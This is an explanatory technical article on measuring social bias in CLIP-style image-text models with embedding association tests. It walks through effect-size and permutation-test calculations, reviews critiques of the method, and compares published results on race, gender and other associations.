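# Measuring social bias in CLIP-style models with embedding association tests on text, images and both

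## CLIP encoders and the idea of an association test

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for texts, trained together to turn a photograph and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Both networks produce embeddings of the same length, so researchers can compare any image with any text or with another image. These models are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. People use them to sort and search pictures, and Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* that they are also parts of image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

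These models learn from captions collected from the web, so their embeddings may reflect how people are described there. An embedding association test (EAT) can check for this by measuring whether the embeddings for one social group lie closer than those for another group to the embeddings for, say, pleasant things. Psychologists developed the design for human participants in 1998, and computer scientists adapted it to words in 2017 and later to images.

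### Two encoders and one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is a convolutional network in some versions and a Vision Transformer in others, while the text encoder is a transformer like those in language models. Each encoder multiplies its output by a matrix so that image and text vectors have the same number of dimensions, then rescales the resulting vector to length one.

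CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources. Its developers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Annotators did not write the captions to order, so the dataset includes whatever the captions imply about groups of people.

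Closeness in the shared space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. For CLIP's vectors, which already have length one, the calculation reduces to multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A single value such as 0.25 means little by itself, so nearly everything that follows depends on comparing one similarity with another.

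### The contrastive loss

Training runs in batches of *N* image-text pairs. For each batch the software computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives *N* × *N* numbers. *N* of these belong to real pairs. The remaining *N*² − *N* belong to mismatches, such as a photograph of a wasp with the caption of a birthday cake. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training drives down, is low when the real pairs have high similarities and the mismatches low ones. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity of image *i* with text *j*, and τ for a "temperature" that controls how much small differences count. Then

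$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the model's probability for the correct caption, given image *i* and all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is its probability for the correct image, given caption *i* and all the images in the batch.

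Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and a photograph of a rose has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. At a temperature τ of 0.07, Radford and colleagues' starting value, which the model adjusts during training, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.77 and the wrong ones about 0.18 and 0.04. Training then changes both encoders slightly to move the photograph closer to its own caption and further from the others. In the real runs a batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions. Any caption paired with a different image counts as wrong, even if it fits.

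Every similarity in this formula is between an image and a text, so the loss never compares two images or two texts. Two photographs of roses will probably end up near each other, since training pulls both towards captions about roses, but no term in the loss sets the distance between them. The same is true of the words "rose" and "love". Radford and colleagues did not start the text encoder from a trained language model, and they left adding a language-modelling objective to future work, so the encoder learned how words relate to one another only from matching texts to images.

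This matters for association tests because some of them use the kind of similarity that training adjusted, while others use similarities that are only a by-product of training. The modality gap, which is the separation between the region where a model places images and the region where it places texts, also complicates these tests.

### Sorting and searching with the same numbers

Zero-shot classification means sorting images into categories without training on labelled examples of those categories. To separate flowers from insects, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "A photo of a flower." and "A photo of an insect." The text encoder embeds both texts, and the image encoder embeds the photograph. The software computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and each text's embedding, turns the similarities into probabilities as in the loss, and returns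 the category with the highest probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the collection's 1.28 million training labels.

The label is placed in a sentence because web captions are seldom a single word, which makes a bare label an unusual input for the text encoder. A bare label can also be ambiguous, since "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Association tests built from single words have the same problem.

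Retrieval reverses the procedure. The user types a query, the text encoder embeds it, and the software ranks a store of images by their similarity to the query. A search for "a trustworthy person" returns the faces nearest to that phrase in the embedding space. If faces from one group are systematically nearer, they will tend to come first, even though nobody wrote a rule to rank them higher.

### The Implicit Association Test

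The design behind all embedding association tests comes from Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, who introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The participant sits at a keyboard and sorts words as fast as possible with a left key and a right key. In the version with flowers and insects there are five steps:

1. Sort flower names from insect names.
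2. Sort pleasant words ("happy", "peace") from unpleasant ones ("rotten", "crash").
3. Do both at once, with words from the two sortings taking turns. Flower names and pleasant words share one key; insect names and unpleasant words share the other.
4. Practise flowers against insects again with the keys swapped.
5. Do both at once with the new keys, so that insect names now share a key with pleasant words.

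Half the participants did the two combined tasks in the opposite order. The computer recorded the time from the appearance of each word to the key press. Experimenters infer the strength of an association from these times. If people are quicker when flowers and pleasant words share a key, they presumably associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly than they do insects. Participants only sorted words during the task and never reported an opinion.

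With 32 psychology students, the difference averaged 167 milliseconds in favour of the flower-and-pleasant pairing. Across this contrast and a parallel one between musical instruments and weapons, the gap was larger for students who did the easy pairing first (223 milliseconds on average) than for those who did it second (129). The students also filled in questionnaires about the same categories, and their answers correlated only weakly with the timed results (0.19 on average). Greenwald and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods measure partly different things, but allowed that people may vary too little in their liking for flowers to produce a high correlation. They chose flowers and insects because nearly everyone leans the same way and the result offends nobody, which makes the pair a good check on the method. A later experiment in the same paper used names typical of Black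 and White Americans, and White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced were faster when the White names shared a key with pleasant words.

Researchers dispute whether the IAT measures hidden attitudes. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that it does, or that adding it to self-reports does much to improve predictions of behaviour. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), who defend the test in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, consider it sound for comparing groups but too unstable for judging a person from one sitting, because scores from two sittings correlate at about 0.50. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, confirmed that individual scores are imprecise but left open what the test measures.

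The imprecision of individual scores matters little for embedding tests, which use only the average direction of the human results. Schimmack's objection matters more, because an embedding test also produces a number with a suggestive name, and researchers have to show what that number is useful for.

### From reaction times to cosines

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to word vectors and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They used GloVe, which assigns each word a vector based on the other words that appear within ten words of it. Their vectors had 300 numbers each and were trained on a web crawl of 840 billion words or word-like units. Vectors have no reaction times, so WEAT uses cosine similarity instead. If a person would be quick to pair "rose" with "happy",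 the vectors for those words should have a high cosine similarity.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft, explains more explicitly why this might work. Earlier psychological research had tied short reaction times to nearness in meaning, which word vectors are supposed to capture. The draft presents this analogy between reaction times and distances between vectors as an assumption. It also explains that the test uses lists of words because most words have several meanings, which makes a comparison between two single words noisy. Finding "programmer" nearer to "man" than to "woman" would suggest a stereotype but fall far short of proving one. Averaging over a list removes some of the noise. The researchers took all their lists from the psychological studies, which removed one obvious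 way of steering the results. They dropped some African American names that were too rare in the web text, and removed the same number of European American names to keep the lists equal in size.

To compare flowers and insects, Caliskan and colleagues averaged each name's cosine similarities with the 25 pleasant words and subtracted the average of its similarities with the 25 unpleasant words. They then compared the scores of the 25 flowers with those of the 25 insects. The flowers were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size (the gap between the groups on a standardised scale) of 1.50, compared with 1.35 for the students in 1998. European American names were also closer to pleasant words than African American names were. The researchers reproduced every human result they tried, but they tried only those that concerned attitudes in society at large and had usable word lists.

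The word vectors and the human subjects show effects in the same direction, and over this many tests that is fairly strong evidence that ordinary text carries the associations people show. The sizes of the effects, 1.50 for the vectors and 1.35 for people, are not directly comparable because they depend on different kinds of variation. The human figure reflects how much the effect varies from one student to another, while the WEAT figure reflects variation between words, such as "daisy" and "orchid". Web text also doesn't represent any definite population, since nobody sampled its writers.

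### Terms and the four settings

WEAT uses the vocabulary of the IAT. The targets, written *X* and *Y*, are the stimuli for the two groups or concepts being compared, here flowers and insects. The attributes, written *A* and *B*, are the stimuli for the two qualities, here pleasant and unpleasant. Valence is the technical term for pleasantness. The word "peace" and a picture people enjoy looking at have positive valence, while "poison" and a repellent picture have negative valence. Researchers call a result stereotype-congruent when it runs in the direction documented in people, and they order the stimuli so that such a result is a positive number. They use the term even for flowers and insects.

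Association tests on GloVe could use only words as stimuli. A CLIP-style model also accepts images, so each side of the comparison can use either words or images, which gives four settings.

| Setting | Targets | Attributes | Does the contrastive loss compare such items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only test | Words: "rose", "daisy" / "wasp", "flea" | Words: "love", "peace" / "filth", "poison" | No |
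| Image-only test | Photos of flowers / photos of insects | Pleasant photos / unpleasant photos | No |
| Image-target test | Photos of flowers / photos of insects | Words: "love", "peace" / "filth", "poison" | Yes |
| Text-target test | Words: "rose", "daisy" / "wasp", "flea" | Pleasant photos / unpleasant photos | Yes |

The text-only test looks like WEAT, but the resemblance is partly superficial. GloVe learns its vectors from how often words occur together, so it models similarity between words directly. In a CLIP-style model, similarity between words is a by-product of training to match images with text.

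The mixed tests closely resemble the tasks these models are used for. An image-target test is much like zero-shot classification with "pleasant" and "unpleasant" as the categories, averaged over many photographs and many words. A text-target test resembles an image search in which "wasp" is the query and the collection contains pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

All four settings measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in the geometry of the embeddings. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with extrinsic bias, a difference in how well a finished application works for different groups. Intrinsic bias would include male words lying nearer than female words to words about careers. A hiring system that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men shows extrinsic bias, and detecting it requires counting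 the system's mistakes.

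## How the effect size and its significance are computed

The same formulas apply in all four settings because any two embeddings have a cosine similarity, whichever encoder produced them. Caliskan and colleagues wrote the formulas for words, and later tests on sentences and images use them almost unchanged. Each test gives an effect size, *d*, and a p-value. The effect size measures how far apart the two groups of targets are, and the p-value is how often a random regrouping of the same targets would produce a gap that large.

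### From cosine similarities to d

Every target first gets a score of its own. For a target *w*, the association score is its average similarity to the *A* attributes minus its average similarity to the *B* attributes:

$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

A small image-target test with invented numbers shows how the scores are computed. *X* is two photographs of flowers, *Y* is two photographs of insects, *A* is two pleasant words and *B* is two unpleasant words. One flower photograph, of a rose, has similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 with the pleasant words and 0.22 and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.24 and 0.21, so the rose's score is the difference, 0.030. The other flower scores 0.020, and the two insects score 0.000 and −0.010.

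The effect size is the difference between the two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the targets together:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score in } X - \text{average score in } Y}{\text{standard deviation of all the scores}}$$

The flowers average 0.025 and the insects −0.005, a gap of 0.030. The four scores have an overall mean of 0.010 and differ from it by 0.020, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.020, so the squared differences add up to 0.0010. Dividing that sum by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.0158. The gap divided by this is a *d* of 1.90. Dividing the sum by three instead, the usual correction when a small sample represents a larger set, gives the sample standard deviation, 0.0183, and a *d* of 1.64.

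The published formula doesn't specify whether to use the sample or population standard deviation. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that the original code used the sample version, and they also used it when they extended the test from words to sentences. Some of the proofs discussed below use the population version. The two differ by about 1% with 25 targets per group and about 3% with eight, so the choice matters mainly for very short lists.

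If every score in the example were ten times larger, the gap would be 0.30 and the standard deviation would also be ten times larger, so *d* would still be 1.90. This helps when comparing models whose similarities have different ranges. But *d* does not reflect the absolute size of the gap, which affects what a model does. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, a label that leads another by 0.03 in similarity is about 1.5 times as probable, while a lead of 0.30 makes it about 73 times as probable.

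### Scoring one item without a comparison group

A positive *d* means that the flowers have a higher average score than the insects. It doesn't establish that flowers are nearer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, because both groups could lean the same way by different amounts. The single-category test (SC-EAT) drops the second group and scores one item against the two attribute lists:

$$d_{SC}(w, A, B) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)}{\operatorname{SD}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w, x)}$$

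The SC-EAT effect size is the rose's association score from before, 0.030, divided by the sample standard deviation of its four similarities, 0.0208, which gives 1.44. This denominator measures how much the attribute words differ in their closeness to a single target, whereas the denominator in the two-group test measures how much the targets differ from one another. An SC-EAT value of 1.44 and a *d* of 1.44 are therefore different measurements, even though both are called "effect size".

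Caliskan and colleagues introduced the single-item score as part of their Word Embedding Factual Association Test. They scored 50 occupation words against female and male words and compared these scores with American labour statistics for 2015. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation.

### The permutation test

The p-value comes from a different statistic, the sum of the *X* scores minus the sum of the *Y* scores. With *s*(*x*) as shorthand for *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*), it is

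$$S(X, Y) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

If the division into flowers and insects had no bearing on the scores, any other division of the same pictures into two equal groups should do about as well. The test therefore regroups the targets in every possible way and counts how often the statistic reaches the value for the real grouping:

$$p = \Pr\left[S(X_i, Y_i) \ge S(X, Y)\right]$$

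Four pictures can form two groups of two in six ways.

| Scores placed in *X* | *S* |
|---|---|
| 0.030 and 0.020 (the real grouping) | 0.060 |
| 0.030 and 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 and −0.010 | 0.000 |
| 0.020 and 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.020 and −0.010 | −0.020 |
| 0.000 and −0.010 | −0.060 |

Only the real grouping reaches 0.060, so *p* is 1/6, or about 0.17. With two targets per group, *p* cannot be lower than this, however cleanly the groups separate. Three targets per group allow 20 splits and a minimum *p* of 0.05, and eight per group allow 12,870 splits.

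Caliskan and colleagues print the formula with ">" instead of the "≥" used above, although their prose refers to a difference that is "observed (or greater)". With ">", the real grouping doesn't count because its statistic can't exceed itself, and *p* in the example is 0 instead of 0.17. May and colleagues explain that this didn't affect the original results because the original code drew 100,000 random regroupings, fitted a normal curve to their statistics and took the p-value from the tail of the curve, where exact ties have zero probability. That method gives 0.05 in the example.

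May and colleagues found that their data did not always follow a normal curve, so they counted splits directly and used "≥". Their program goes through every split when there are 100,000 or fewer. Otherwise, it draws 99,999 splits at random and adds one to the count of successes, so *p* never falls below 0.00001. This procedure is more cautious, and it is the only defensible one for very short lists.

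For the normal-curve version, the p-value follows from *d* and the length of the lists. Write *m* for the number of targets in each group and take *d* with the sample standard deviation. Over all regroupings, *S* averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2*m*) times that of the scores, while the real grouping has an *S* of *m* times the gap between the group averages. Measured in standard deviations, the real grouping therefore lies at

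$$z = d\sqrt{m/2}$$

The formula closely matches the published values. For flowers and insects, with a *d* of 1.50 and 25 words each, *z* is 5.3 and the tail probability is about 0.00000006; Caliskan and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.0000001. For mathematics and arts words, with a *d* of 1.06 and eight words each, the formula gives 0.017, and they reported 0.018.

Significance therefore depends heavily on the number of stimuli. With eight targets per group, *d* has to reach about 0.82 before the one-sided p-value drops below 0.05, while with 25 per group 0.47 is enough. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect size does not guarantee greater statistical significance.

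In May and colleagues' test of European American and African American names, one encoder had a *d* of 0.52 on single names, which was not significant at the 0.01 level. A different encoder had the same *d* on full sentences, and that result remained significant even after correction for multiple tests. The sentence version puts each name into several templates, such as "This is Adam." and "Adam is here.", which multiplies the number of targets. But sentences about the same name are hardly independent, so shuffling them as separate items probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

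Ghate and colleagues call a result "a significant effect size" when *d* is at least 0.2, and 70.23% of their 3,406 results on CLIP-style models meet that threshold. The threshold is the conventional one for a small effect and is not based on a permutation test. With eight targets per group, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.34.

A p-value above the threshold is weak evidence for any conclusion. May and colleagues stress that the test can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent, since other words might have produced an effect.

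### The ceiling of 2

When *X* and *Y* have the same number of targets, *d* cannot exceed 2. Call the gap between the group averages Δ. The overall mean lies halfway between them, so each group average is Δ/2 from it. The total variance of the scores is then the variance within the groups, *v*², plus a part that comes from the gap itself:

$$\sigma^2 = v^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{4}$$

The standard deviation σ is therefore never smaller than Δ/2, so *d* = Δ/σ is never larger than 2. It reaches 2 only if all the *X* targets share one score and all the *Y* targets share another. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is slightly lower, at 1.98 for 25 targets per group, 1.94 for eight and 1.73 for two.

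Cohen's *d*, the effect size common in psychology, has no such ceiling in its usual form because its denominator is the spread within the groups. Write *c* = Δ/*v* for that version. Substituting it into the equation for the variance gives

$$d = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + c^2/4}}$$

In the worked example, each score lies 0.005 from its group's average, so the spread within the groups is 0.005 and *c* is 0.030/0.005, or 6. For this value, the formula gives 1.90, which matches the population value found earlier. Other values of *c* convert as follows.

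| Association test *d* | Gap measured in within-group spreads, *c* |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 2.27 |
| 1.9 | 6.08 |

Researchers conventionally call *d* values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. The ceiling of 2 barely affects these values but compresses larger ones. When *d* rises from 1.5 to 1.9, the gap between the groups relative to the spread within them nearly triples. For the same reason, averages and differences of *d* across models are hard to interpret when many of the values are near 2.

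The labels also mislead in a way that no conversion can fix. The spread in an association test depends on which stimuli were chosen, often for being typical of their category. Twenty-five familiar flowers may have similar scores simply because they are all good examples of flowers, and that small spread raises *d*. A "large" *d* means that the two lists' scores overlap little. The gap between the lists may still be tiny when measured in cosine similarity, and the label does not measure harm.

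### Objections to the formula

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examined the shortest possible lists, with one target in each group and one attribute on each side. The standard deviation of two scores is half their difference, so *d* is always 2 or −2. (With the sample standard deviation, it is 1.41 or −1.41.) "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". For "dog" and "cat", *d* was 2 even though their association with "womanly" and "manly" differed by only 0.001.

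They also reported p-values of 0 for these comparisons and called the associations highly significant. Those p-values depend on the strict ">" sign. Two targets allow only two groupings, so under May and colleagues' rule the p-value is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other, and no such comparison could be significant. The original tests used longer lists, with at least six targets per group. The comparisons still show that changing the attribute words can reverse the sign. Longer lists make this less likely but do not rule it out.

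The same paper also proves that a target relating equally to "man" and "woman" in the training text can have unequal cosine similarities with them if one word is more common. This happens because cosine similarity divides by vector length, and in GloVe and the similar method word2vec, common words tend to have vectors of a different length from rare ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing the cosine with the unscaled dot product of the target word's vector and a direction derived from pairs such as "man" and "woman". Their proof assumes embeddings built from a table of word co-occurrences. CLIP-style models learn differently and use cosine similarity in training itself, so the proof doesn't apply to them, although word frequency may affect their embeddings in other ways.

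Longer lists bring a different problem, because individual leanings can cancel out. Suppose the four scores in the worked example belonged to different pictures, with 0.030 and −0.010 in *X* and 0.020 and 0.000 in *Y*. Both groups would average 0.010 and *d* would be 0, although three of the four pictures lean towards one side or the other. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, prove that this can happen in general. They also point out that *d* is undefined when all the targets have the same score, because the denominator is then zero. A model that placed every flower and every insect equally close to "pleasant" would therefore have no effect size, although one might expect 0.

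Unlike *d*, the raw association score is 0 exactly when an item is equally close to both attribute lists on average. But its largest possible value is the distance between the average *A* vector and the average *B* vector (after rescaling each attribute vector to length one), which differs from model to model. A raw score of 0.03 might be near the maximum in one model and a small fraction of it in another. Schröder and colleagues conclude that magnitudes can be compared across models for *d* but not for the raw score.

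Schröder and colleagues use a narrow notion of comparability, which requires only that the extreme values be the same for any attributes. This is true of *d* because of the ceiling. Effect sizes from two models can still be hard to compare because, as the researchers note, a smaller spread within the groups raises *d* even if the gap between the groups stays the same. Their definition of bias is also stricter than the one behind the test, because it counts a set as biased if even one item in it leans toward one set of attributes. In the example, a *d* of 0 is a reasonable answer to whether a model treats two groups differently, but a poor answer to whether any individual picture is near an insult.

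### What averaging leaves out

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that both *d* and the permutation test treat each association score as a single observation, although it is already an average over many cosine similarities. Similarities that vary widely from one attribute word to the next can have the same average as similarities that hardly vary, so neither calculation reflects the difference.

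They illustrate this with a simulation that contains no bias. It pairs each of sixteen targets, eight per group, with each of sixteen attributes, and draws all 256 values from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. Averaging over eight attributes on each side reduces the standard deviation of a target's score to 0.04, which is the denominator of *d*. Longer attribute lists would reduce it further. A large effect size may therefore be partly due to the number of attribute words.

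They picked an unusual sample from the simulated data, with a *d* of 1.27 and a low p-value, and compared the unaveraged values. Similarities to the *A* attributes differed between the groups with a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.061. For the *B* attributes, the p-value was 0.22. They also plotted the individual values and saw nothing remarkable except a few outliers.

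The simulation is weaker evidence than they suggest. They estimate that about 38% of bias-free samples have an effect at least this large, but with eight targets per group the share should be under 1%. When all the values are independent draws from one distribution, a permutation test produces false positives at about the rate set by its significance level.

Averaging is a bigger concern with real embeddings, because their values are not independent. Caliskan and colleagues' formula regroups the targets but keeps the attributes fixed, so the p-value reflects only the uncertainty about targets. If one pleasant word lay near all the flower pictures for some unrelated reason, all the flowers' scores would rise together. The permutation test would detect a consistent difference, but the p-value would not show that it came from one word.

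Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to every individual cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). They use it to estimate each target word's average distance from several kinds of attribute word, assuming that these averages vary around an overall average. The model gives a range of plausible values for each word and for the whole list, rather than a single number. They also add two control lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary words about people, because a word for a social group may lie near any word about human life without a stereotype being involved.

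The model gave wide ranges and mostly small differences when applied to lists about religion, gender and race in three sets of word embeddings. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that short word lists usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. The controls are perhaps the more useful part of the proposal, because an ordinary association test has no built-in standard for judging whether a difference is unremarkable.

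### Reporting three levels

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, keep the original formula but report the quantities that it combines. Level 1 of their multilevel test is the usual *d* with its p-value. Level 2 applies the SC-EAT to a whole target group *T*. It first averages the group's similarity to each attribute *x*, written *u*(*T*, *x*), and then calculates

$$d_{T} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} u(T, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} u(T, b)}{\operatorname{SD}_{x \in A \cup B}\, u(T, x)}$$

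Its permutation test regroups the attributes, which the original test holds fixed. Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosine similarities for each of the four pairings of a target group with an attribute list.

At Level 2, each group can lean significantly towards *A*, towards *B* or towards neither, which makes nine possible patterns.

| | *Y* leans to *A* | *Y* leans to neither | *Y* leans to *B* |
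|---|---|---|---|
| ***X* leans to *A*** | A-Uniform | AX-Singular | AB-Divergent |
| ***X* leans to neither** | AY-Singular | Non-Directional | BY-Singular |
| ***X* leans to *B*** | BA-Divergent | BX-Singular | B-Uniform |

A large positive *d* can occur without the AB-Divergent pattern that readers tend to assume, with *X* close to *A* and *Y* close to *B*. Wolfe and colleagues re-examined the ten original tests on GloVe, all of which had large and significant effects. They found the pattern only for flowers and insects and for instruments and weapons, and in none of the tests about social groups. Young and old people's names, for example, had a *d* of 1.21, but both sets were more associated with pleasant words than unpleasant ones, with Level 2 values of 1.09 and 0.94, so it would be wrong to report that the embeddings associate old people's names with unpleasantness.

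Level 3 can also show that cosine similarity is a poor measure for a particular model. In the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, all the average similarities lay between 0.97 and 0.99, so the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. One test still gave a significant *d* of −1.20, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns tiny differences into large effect sizes.

Wolfe and colleagues then ran five image-target tests on the best-performing CLIP model that OpenAI released, first using words alone as attributes and then putting each word in the phrase "a picture that brings to mind". An asterisk marks a significant result.

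| Image targets (*X* / *Y*) | Text attributes (*A* / *B*) | *d*, bare words | *d*, with phrase | *X* alone, bare → phrase | *Y* alone, bare → phrase | Pattern both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.88* | 1.84* | 0.87* → 1.04* | −1.03* → −0.74* | AB-Divergent |
| White / Black people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.05* | −1.20* | −1.27* → −0.94* | −1.40* → −0.87* | B-Uniform |
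| Thin / heavy people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.58* | 1.42* | −0.44 → −0.24 | −0.90* → −0.51* | BY-Singular |
| Men / women | Career / family | 0.46* | 0.29 | 1.66* → 1.25* | 1.54* → 1.09* | A-Uniform |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 0.81* | 0.49 | 0.19 → −0.53 | −0.33 → −0.80 | Non-Directional |

Adding the phrase reversed the result for race. With bare words, the model appeared to favour White people by a large and significant margin, and with the phrase it appeared to favour Black people by a slightly larger one. In both versions, pictures of both groups were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. A researcher who ran only one version and reported only *d* would have seemed to have a clear result, without knowing that a few neutral words could reverse it.

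The patterns depend on significance, and therefore on list length. Arts pictures with the phrase have a Level 2 value of −0.80 and count as leaning neither way, while pictures of heavy people have a value of −0.51 and count as leaning towards unpleasant words. The male and female lists have eight words each, and the pleasant and unpleasant lists have 25. The science and arts pattern may look stable partly because its lists are short. It is also unclear what a shared lean towards unpleasant words means without a control, since photographs of almost any person might have it. A set of neutral pictures, like Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's neutral words, would help to show whether they do.

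For race, the averages at Level 3 show a difference that the other two levels remove by subtraction. With bare words, pictures of White people had an average similarity of 0.16 with pleasant words and 0.18 with unpleasant ones, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for pictures of Black people. Pictures of White people were therefore closer to both kinds of word by 0.02, and adding the phrase did not change this difference. In an image search, they would therefore tend to come first for both pleasant and unpleasant words, whatever the sign of *d*.

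## Tests with text alone and tests with images alone

Scores on an association test depend heavily on which sentences or pictures represent the groups and pleasantness. In a text-only test, researchers choose the text around each word and whether to use first names or group terms. Photographs are harder to control because a picture of a person also includes a background, lighting and a facial expression.

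### Words in neutral sentences

May and colleagues designed the templates of their sentence version, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), to add as little meaning as possible to the word inserted in them. Ghate and colleagues used six of these templates for the pleasant and unpleasant words in their tests of CLIP-style models. One is "This is the word ...", and the others replace "This is" with "That is", "There is", "Here is", "They are" or "Those are". With 25 pleasant words, the six templates give 150 sentences for the text encoder to embed.

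People who write captions have little reason to write template sentences such as "This is the word love". That sentence would suit a photograph of lettering on a mug or in a tattoo, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learns to recognise printed text in images during training. The template may therefore move every embedding towards pictures of writing. "Those are the word happy" is ungrammatical, and probably very few captions resemble it.

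The template may raise some similarities more than others, which would distort the association score. An equal rise would cancel out. In the image-target tests described above, the phrase "a picture that brings to mind" was also supposed to be neutral, but it reversed the result for race.

Sentence form also affects how well CLIP matches images with texts. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CLIP tends to give higher scores to sentences of average length, so it is more likely to pick a wrong caption when the right one is short and the wrong one is long. CLIP's scores also rise with word frequency and concreteness, and concrete words raise the scores of wrong captions as well as right ones. These findings concern similarity between an image and a text and may not apply to similarity between two texts, but they are a reason to match word lists for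 frequency and concreteness as well as pleasantness.

### Pleasantness in the text encoder

CLIP's contrastive loss never compares two texts, so distances between its text embeddings may not mean much. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) examined this in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* by comparing CLIP's text encoder with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has nearly the same design but learned by predicting the next word.

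The mean cosine similarity between pairs of sentence embeddings was at least 0.97 in every layer of GPT-2. In CLIP, it started at 0.98 and fell to 0.25 in the top layer. CLIP's text embeddings therefore point in many different directions, so cosine similarity is more informative for them than for GPT-2's.

Another check, ValNorm, measures how closely embeddings match human ratings of valence (pleasantness). It calculates each rated word's SC-EAT effect size against pleasant and unpleasant words, then correlates the effect sizes with the ratings. CLIP embeds a text by projecting the vector at its end-of-text marker into the space shared with images. Before projection, this top-layer vector gave a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.17 for the corresponding vector in GPT-2. CLIP's vectors for individual words reached 0.88 in a middle layer, equal to the best earlier result, which came from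 GloVe.

CLIP's text encoder orders words by pleasantness much as people do, although its training never directly required this. This makes text-only tests on CLIP more credible than one would expect from the loss function alone. The result also weakens the case for templates, because Wolfe and Caliskan gave the encoder each word without a sentence around it.

It is less clear why CLIP does so well. Unlike GPT-2, it was trained contrastively and with images, and Wolfe and Caliskan do not determine which of these differences matters. The training text also differed, since CLIP learned from captions and GPT-2 from web pages. Even if CLIP's text encoder orders ordinary words well, it may not have a stable representation of a social group or of a first name that was rare in its training data.

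### First names and group terms

Ghate and colleagues ran eight text-only tests. One compared flowers with insects, and another compared instruments with weapons. Three tests concerned race, two using first names to represent the groups and one using terms for the groups. Two concerned gender, one using names and the other using terms. The only age test used names typical of younger and older people.

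First names can evoke a group without mentioning it, and the Implicit Association Test used them too. In captions, though, a name usually refers to a particular person, often a famous one, so its embedding may reflect what a few actors or politicians look like and where they tend to be photographed. Names also hint at age, class and nationality. A difference between two lists of names could come from any of these.

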